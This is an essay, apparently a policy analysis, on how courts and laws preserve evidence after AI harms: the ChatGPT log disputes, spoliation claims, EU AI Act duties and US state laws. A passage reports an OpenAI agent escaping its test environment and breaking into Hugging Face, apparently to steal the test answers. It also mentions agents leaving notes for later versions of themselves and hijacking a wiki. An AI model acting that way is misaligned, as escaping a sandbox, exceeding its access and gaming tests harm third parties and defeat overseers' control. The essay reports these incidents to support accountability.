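Giving the logs to the publishers intruded on users' privacy, as keeping them had. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and wanted to supply only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

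Judge Wang ordered disclosure of all 20 million ChatGPT logs on 7 November 2025. The publishers called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI (2025) argued in December that disclosing so much private information conflicted with the rule that evidence requests must be proportionate. Most of the people in the sample had nothing to do with the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Judge Wang replied that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users. The logs no longer identified them, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the data.

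Judge Stein upheld the disclosure on 5 January 2026 (2026 WL 21676). He contrasted the chats with secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of getting evidence. The National Law Review (2026) treated the decision as a guide to how courts will weigh users' privacy in such cases.

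The comparison with wiretaps is reasonable but limited, because a person who tells a chatbot about an illness hasn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it, even with the names removed. The protective order probably does more to protect users' privacy than the fact that they typed the words willingly.

Privacy measures can also make evidence useless. OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers said it still hid many of their names and web domains.

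In March the publishers won access to a much larger set of logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, all from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text. Logs from before a fix would also be valuable to an incident investigator, because a sample taken afterwards reveals little about the system that caused the harm. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as recently discovered and noted that the parties still had to agree on safeguards for users.

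### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting evidence and hiding its ability to search the rest. OpenAI had told the court in May 2025 that it could not search a large set of logs for particular content. Nearly a year later, its witness Vincent Monaco testified about two collections, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had already removed personal details from them and built tools to look for copied text. The publishers believe they spent months negotiating over a sample they might never have needed.

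Their complaints about lost data cover several different things:

- OpenAI deleted billions of chats that users had erased or had held with history switched off, and nearly all of its API logs.
- On at least 24 occasions it compressed ordinary chats, tens of billions in all, so that nobody could search them.
- After the order of May 2025 it kept deleting. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

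Rule 37(e) treats these losses differently. Compressed chats aren't necessarily lost, since OpenAI built the 20-million-chat sample by retrieving and decompressing stored conversations. Deleted chats are gone, but other chats may partly replace them when the question is about averages. Suppose ChatGPT copied an article in 1% of the chats that survive and 3% of those that users deleted, and users deleted one chat in ten. The true rate would be 1.2%, so an estimate from the surviving chats would be somewhat too low but still useful. A sample can't help an injured person in the same way, because their case may depend entirely on one missing conversation.

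The deletions after May 2025 may carry the most legal risk for OpenAI. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Wang mentioned a continuing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". When a party disobeys an order, the judge can penalize it under Rule 37(b) without proof of intent, and courts in New York have applied the rule to ordinary negligence. A preservation order therefore makes a later loss easier to punish, even if it only repeats a duty the company already had.

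The publishers want the court to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise or using the 20-million sample. They also want the jury to be told about the deletions, and they want to recover their costs.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The company told the court in August that the publishers had misdescribed routine practices in a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). It also called the publishers' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to the millions of dollars it had spent on supplying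 evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the main case was also still awaiting a decision. The public version of the motion hides much of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders can't judge how far it supports the publishers' reading. The authors suing alongside the publishers planned a separate motion about books data that they say OpenAI destroyed. That motion would test how the same rules apply to training data.

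In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results that the publishers' experts had stored on one of the machines OpenAI provided for examining training data. Investigators who work on a company's own computers, as an AI accident board might have to, should save their results elsewhere every day.

### Messages set to delete themselves

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a similar accusation against xAI, saying it had systematically destroyed messages that it should have kept for a lawsuit. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI had filed that suit against Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's products.

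The accusation relies mainly on a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. According to the statement, senior staff discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and later on X's XChat. Musk set his messages to disappear within a week, and executives used shorter periods for more sensitive subjects. The former officer could not recall receiving any instruction to preserve records, though xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

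The witness now works for OpenAI, which is a reason to treat the account with caution. xAI had denied a formal request to admit using such apps for relevant messages, saying it wasn't aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could expect to find messages designed to vanish. It asked the judge to order xAI to stop using the apps, let OpenAI investigate with a neutral forensic expert, and consider heavier penalties afterwards.

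OpenAI argued that the duty to preserve evidence began by 10 June 2024, more than fourteen months before the suit. On that day, Apple announced its deal with OpenAI and Musk publicly threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. If a court accepted this argument, it would also be easier to argue that an AI company's duty begins with an angry public complaint about its product.

Messages between executives raise much weaker privacy concerns than strangers' conversations with a chatbot. They can be just as important after an incident, because the weights and logs may show what a model did but not what its makers knew. If xAI's staff discussed the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts on Signal, the best account of that week could have disappeared by the next one. (OpenAI's filing concerns competition and doesn't allege this.)

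### Orders from regulators and coroners

A regulator can order a company to keep evidence without first suing it. On 8 January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. This extended an earlier order about X's algorithms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for disobeying such an order.

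The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok later that month. As announced, the retention order ends on 31 December 2026, so the Commission would need to extend it if the investigation lasts longer. The order came six months after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. It could protect whatever X still had about them, but it could not recover logs that had expired in the autumn.

Since autumn 2025, a coroner in Britain investigating a child's death has been able to ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to send data preservation notices to online services. A company that receives one must keep for a year information about the child's use of its service, and Ofcom can extend that period. Bereaved parents had campaigned for this after finding that companies had deleted their children's data before a coroner could ask for it.

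The notices take effect only when a coroner acts, which may be weeks after the death. In February 2026 the government promised to make preservation the default. The change is sensible because 30 days can easily pass before a family has unlocked the child's phone and found out which apps to ask about.

The notices cover chatbots unevenly. They apply to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, which are those that let users share content with one another or search the web. ChatGPT's search function and a site where users share invented characters are likely to qualify. A simple companion app, where a child talks only to the software, may not. The government has promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, but that alone wouldn't guarantee that preservation notices could apply to them. A notice would not have helped the estate of Suzanne Adams, because neither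 she nor her son was a child.

### Has anyone ordered a company to keep a model?

The closest examples come from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI didn't realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI.

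On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The request covered "all materials relating in any way" to the unreleased model, along with records of earlier break-ins and of notes that an agent had left for later versions of itself. The letter was a request rather than an order, but after receiving it, OpenAI could no longer claim that it didn't expect a dispute. The attorneys general warned that failing to act could bring penalties for spoliation.

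The Alabama Attorney General's Office followed with a binding demand. Its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) required OpenAI to produce all materials about the unreleased model and not to destroy anything relevant. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to identify who had destroyed it, when, how and why. The subpoena defined the incident through two web pages as they stood on particular days in August, so that later changes to the pages would not affect the definition.

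Neither document mentions model weights. They may be covered anyway, because the subpoena uses the definition of a document in the federal evidence rules, where a "recording" includes numbers stored in any form. But its instructions call for documents as images of letter-sized pages, a format much better suited to emails than to weights. OpenAI could in good faith keep every report about the model, yet continue training and overwrite the only copy of the version that escaped.

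| Measure | What it protects | How long | Does it name model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York court order, May 2025 | ChatGPT and API logs due for deletion | New logs until 26 September 2025; those already set aside for longer | No |
| European Commission order, January 2026 | X's internal documents and data about Grok | To the end of 2026 | Not in the public announcement |
| UK preservation notice | A dead child's data on regulated services | One year, which Ofcom can extend | No |
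| Attorneys general's letter, August 2026 | Records of the Hugging Face break-in and the models involved | No end date | No, but "all materials" may include them |
| Alabama subpoena, August 2026 | The same, with a duty to explain losses | No end date | No, but its definition of a document may include them |

No public order appears to have expressly required a company to keep a model's weights, let alone a copy that still runs.

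### What an order can still achieve

A court order can prevent further loss of evidence, and a penalty can shift the harm from earlier losses onto whoever caused them. If the clinic deliberately destroys its log, the jury can presume that the log showed the wrong dose. This presumption may win the patient compensation, but it doesn't establish whether the dose came from a misprinted leaflet, an edited prompt or the model. Other clinics using the same system therefore wouldn't learn the cause from the verdict. The next section covers the presumptions in EU product liability law.

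Courts therefore need to act quickly more than they need to impose severe penalties, because a modest order in the first week can save a log that no later fine can restore. Judges can issue temporary orders before hearing the full dispute, but someone has to ask, and a person who has just been hurt by a chatbot seldom has a lawyer who knows about records such as system prompts.

A better preservation letter would, at no extra cost, name the exact snapshot, or give the date and time if nobody outside the company knows its name. It would ask for the weights, the system prompt with its change history, the assembled contexts, the filters and serving software, and any encryption keys needed to read the logs. A company that received this list would struggle to claim later that it thought the letter covered only emails.

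The weights should also be the easiest item for a judge to order a company to keep. OpenAI's best arguments against preserving logs were the burden and the privacy of millions of people. A copy of the weights costs very little to store and raises much smaller privacy concerns than the logs do. The company's fear of theft is more serious, but a judge can address much of it by letting the company keep the copy offline and deciding later who may test it.

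## What AI laws require companies to keep

A law can require companies to keep records from the start, as the finance rules do, without waiting for a preservation letter. The most detailed such law for AI is the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Its record-keeping rules apply mainly to high-risk systems, which are those used as safety components in certain regulated products or for listed purposes such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams. The rules usually don't cover general chatbots, which are the subject of the best-known lawsuits over AI harms.

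### Logs and documents for high-risk systems

Four articles of the Act cover most of the records an investigator would want. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
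| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and quality records | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |

Article 12 requires less detail in logs than it appears to. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and check how it operates. But the Act lists what a log entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Logs for those systems must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. A company that sells a CV-screening tool could log only each applicant's score, without the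 system prompt or the assembled context, and argue that it had complied.

By the earlier estimate, the six-month minimum would preserve about 64% of the logs people need if they ask for them after an average of 180 days, but only 39% if they take an average of a year, as rejected job applicants may well do. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that other laws, particularly on data protection, can shorten the period.

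Providers must keep the technical documentation much longer. It must describe the system's version and design, its training data, its test results and the changes the provider made over its lifetime. Each EU country must also decide how authorities can get these documents if a provider based there goes bankrupt, a problem that most record-keeping rules don't cover. An investigator could use the documentation to find out which tests the provider ran before a change, but not to run the system again.

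Both log-keeping duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a recruiter's tool sends CVs to a rented model, the model's supplier may hold the most useful records. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The maker could ask for snapshot names and longer storage in this agreement, but isn't required to.

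None of the four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore launch a CV-screening tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to keep a log under the Act. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but rewriting the system prompt might not.

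### Changing a system after an incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Under paragraph 6, it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

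This is the closest AI law comes to the aviation rule on preserving wreckage, but it is weaker. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission or save a copy of the system first. The rule also covers only investigations that alter the system, so a company that edits a prompt to stop further harm could argue that it was making a repair and hadn't begun to investigate.

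The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines alterations more broadly, as any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment, and the provider must report these changes before making them. Examples include software updates and configuration changes to the parts involved, edits to log files, overwritten training data, and switching off monitoring tools. A prompt edit would very likely count as a configuration change. The provider could still make an urgent fix within minutes, since it only needs to notify the authorities first.

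The draft guidance also covers harm from human decisions based on an AI system's output, such as a bank refusing a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly labeled the applicant unreliable. A deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including the investigation. A small recruitment firm could therefore have to investigate a system whose weights and training data it has never seen.

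The Commission appears not to have published a final version, and the draft still has blank entries in several of its lists. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't start until December 2027. It probably has no practical effect before then.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a voluntary code that the European Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025.

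The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report on an incident, depending on the harm. This report must identify the model, the chain of events and the harm. The company must later supply a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

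Signatories to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* must keep documentation for at least five years of all the relevant information they gather about an incident. For at least ten years after a model's release, they must keep descriptions of its architecture, safety tests and safeguards, and of how it fits into products. The Code's *Transparency Chapter* also requires them to keep old versions of the model's documentation for ten years, so a later update can't erase what the company told regulators.

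These long retention periods apply to documents about the model and the incident. For example, a company must give the authorities "a description of material available" rather than the material itself. If staff summarise a conversation and let the original expire, they may have met the commitment but lost the evidence that would show whether the summary was fair.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal's commentary on the Commission's reporting template, explains that warning signs are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. The Commission therefore expects providers to track relevant information beforehand, but the code doesn't specify which logs to keep before an incident or for how long.

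### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

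The July amendments gave the AI Office a potentially more useful power, to order a company to retain "all data and documents" the office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. The office can use this power before formally opening an investigation. It covers chatbots that run on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that disobeys can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). The earlier order to retain records about Grok came under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

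A retention order must relate to an obligation under the AI Act, though. The Act bans AI that manipulates people into serious harm and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Bad medical advice from a general chatbot may breach neither rule. The AI Office would then have to rely on its separate powers over the underlying model, which let it demand documents and, if the model still exists, test it.

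Two incidents in 2026 exposed further gaps. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the code sets no obvious reporting deadline when a model misbehaves without causing concrete harm. TNW also notes that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, while OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a model it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report that break-in, but that the rules may not cover similar incidents in future. It would be odd if companies had the weakest duties for their most capable models, which they often use internally for months before release.

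### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. They can seek it under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that go on the market after that date and treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Someone who suffers a physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

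That is still hard to prove without the company's records, so the directive gives courts a way to obtain them:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents.
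3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the injured person still has to prove the harm and, in most cases, its connection to the defect.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. This presumption may matter more for AI than the one about withheld evidence.

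The second step is limited because a company can disclose only evidence that it has, and the directive contains no general duty to keep any. A company that refuses to hand over an old system prompt risks losing the case, but if it deleted the prompt on schedule a year earlier, it can reply that it has nothing to disclose. The presumption therefore favours routine deletion, as the American rules on lost evidence do. National law may help. German courts, for instance, can ease a claimant's burden of proof if the other side culpably destroyed evidence.

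The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order specific measures to preserve evidence about high-risk systems. If a company disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

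The loss is real but limited. The proposal would not have helped people harmed by a general chatbot, and a court would still have had to act before the records expired. Courts in some countries already have similar powers. In France, for example, a judge can order measures to preserve evidence before anyone sues. But a claimant's chance of getting a log preserved now depends on the country they live in.

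### American state laws

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws covering developers of the most powerful models, but the laws differ in how much they would help an investigator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, along with some cases of stolen weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The largest developers must publish a safety framework,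 and any developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The state then replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, which has no equivalent rule.

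Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors need documents, so companies will probably keep more of them. But an audit of how a company manages catastrophic risks is unlikely to make it preserve an individual user's conversation.

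Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. The break-in was one of the most serious AI incidents so far, yet nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

California's rules on hiring are more useful for ordinary harms. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with other personnel records. This covers the inputs and outputs of a decision and any data used to adapt the system for that employer. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. A rejected applicant in California therefore has a much better chance of finding the evidence than one in the EU will under the AI Act's six-month requirement.

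Like California's SB 524 on police reports, the hiring rules work because they cover one kind of decision that affects an identifiable person. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is less helpful to investigators. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the reports will exclude personal information and won't let the state read the conversations.

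### One chatbot, eight months

An invented case shows how the rules would work together. In 2027, a large AI company that has signed the Code of Practice launches a chatbot that runs on its own model. On 1 March 2028, a man in Munich asks the chatbot about his heart medication in a temporary chat, which the company deletes after 30 days. The chatbot tells him to stop taking the drug, and he ends up in hospital. On 2 March, the company, which doesn't know about the man, notices a pattern of bad medical answers and edits the system prompt. His doctor writes to the company on 20 March. The company retires the model on 1 November, and the man sues in December.

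| Law | Does it apply? | What it would have saved by December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No, because this is a general chatbot | Nothing |
| AI Office retention order | Only if the AI Office acts, and the order relates to a duty under the Act | Whatever the order covered that still existed when it arrived |
| Code of Practice | Yes, from 20 March at the latest | The incident file for five years and the model's documentation for ten |
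| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Nothing by itself, but the court can order disclosure of what is left |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes to the company, but one hospital stay isn't a critical safety incident | Some safety documents, and nothing about this conversation |
| California's hiring rules | No | Nothing |

The Code of Practice comes closest to preserving the conversation. The doctor's letter arrives 11 days before the chat expires on 31 March, so the company has time to copy the chat. But the first report isn't due until 4 April, and the inputs and outputs belong in the root cause analysis, which can come later. A company that worked strictly to the deadlines could file its first report on time and then discover that the chat had expired. The code would require it to record that gap in its report.

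The AI Office could order the company to keep the chat if someone alerted it quickly. The man could complain to it directly, but a national regulator that asks the AI Office to step in may have to wait up to four months to learn whether it will. Four months from 20 March is 20 July, well after the chat is deleted.

No rule clearly requires the company to keep the old system prompt. Article 73(6) would have required the company to notify the authorities before the edit if the chatbot had been high-risk and the company had known of a serious incident, but neither was true. The root cause analysis should cover what contributed to the answer, so the company might keep the old wording in its incident file, but a vague summary of the edit might also be enough.

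In December, the man has a screenshot and his hospital records, which should be enough to make the claim plausible. The court can order the company to hand over the incident file and the old prompt, if it still exists. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If both the prompt and the conversation are gone, the man will need to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases. The company may also argue that his complaint is about information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

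Even if the chatbot had been classified as high-risk, the company would have had to keep its logs only until 1 September, two months before it retired the model and three months before the lawsuit. The Product Liability Directive, however, generally lets people sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and up to 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear.

### No duty to keep the weights

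None of these laws appears to require a company to keep a model's weights, let alone in a form that still runs. The EU's ten-year rules cover documents. The AI Office could probably include weights when it orders a company to retain "all data", but only if it acts before the company deletes them. Even then, the company might satisfy the order by keeping a file of weights that nobody could load.

The laws mention model weights mostly in connection with theft. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report stolen weights, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect them. But a company may not have to tell anyone if it deletes the only copy of a model involved in a death.

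The man in Munich could therefore win his case without anyone learning why the chatbot told him to stop taking his medicine. Existing rules let the company decide whether to keep the weights, prompts and serving software that an expert would need for a replay.

### Objections about cost and secrecy

Companies have had some success arguing that record-keeping costs too much. The July amendments cite a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as one reason for the delay, and they let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. The burden is real for a firm with ten employees, which may have to hire a lawyer to find out whether its product is high-risk.

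The cost of storing the records is a much weaker objection. A hiring tool that assesses 10,000 applicants a day and keeps 100 kilobytes for each, enough for the CV, the prompt and the answer, would produce about 183 gigabytes of logs in six months. Storing them would cost less than $4 a month at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Keeping logs for California's four years would cost about $29 a month. Most of the expense is in designing the logs, protecting them and answering requests for them, and a longer retention period adds relatively little to the design cost.

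Secrecy is a more serious concern, because technical documentation can reveal how a company trained and tested its model. The usual reply, as with system prompts, is that companies mostly have to keep the information or give it to officials, not publish it. For instance, SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Product Liability Directive requires courts to protect trade secrets. These protections won't fully reassure a company that doubts whether a regulator can keep hackers out. Such a company could let officials inspect the most sensitive material on its own premises, and the AI Office already has the power to carry out inspections there.

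Companies may also fear that careful records will help the people who sue them. Under the Commission's template, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. The fear is reasonable, since a court can order a company to disclose an honest root cause analysis, while a company that never looked for the cause has nothing to disclose. Legislators could reduce the advantage of not investigating by requiring every company to keep the same basic records, and by extending the presumption of defect to companies that fail to keep them.
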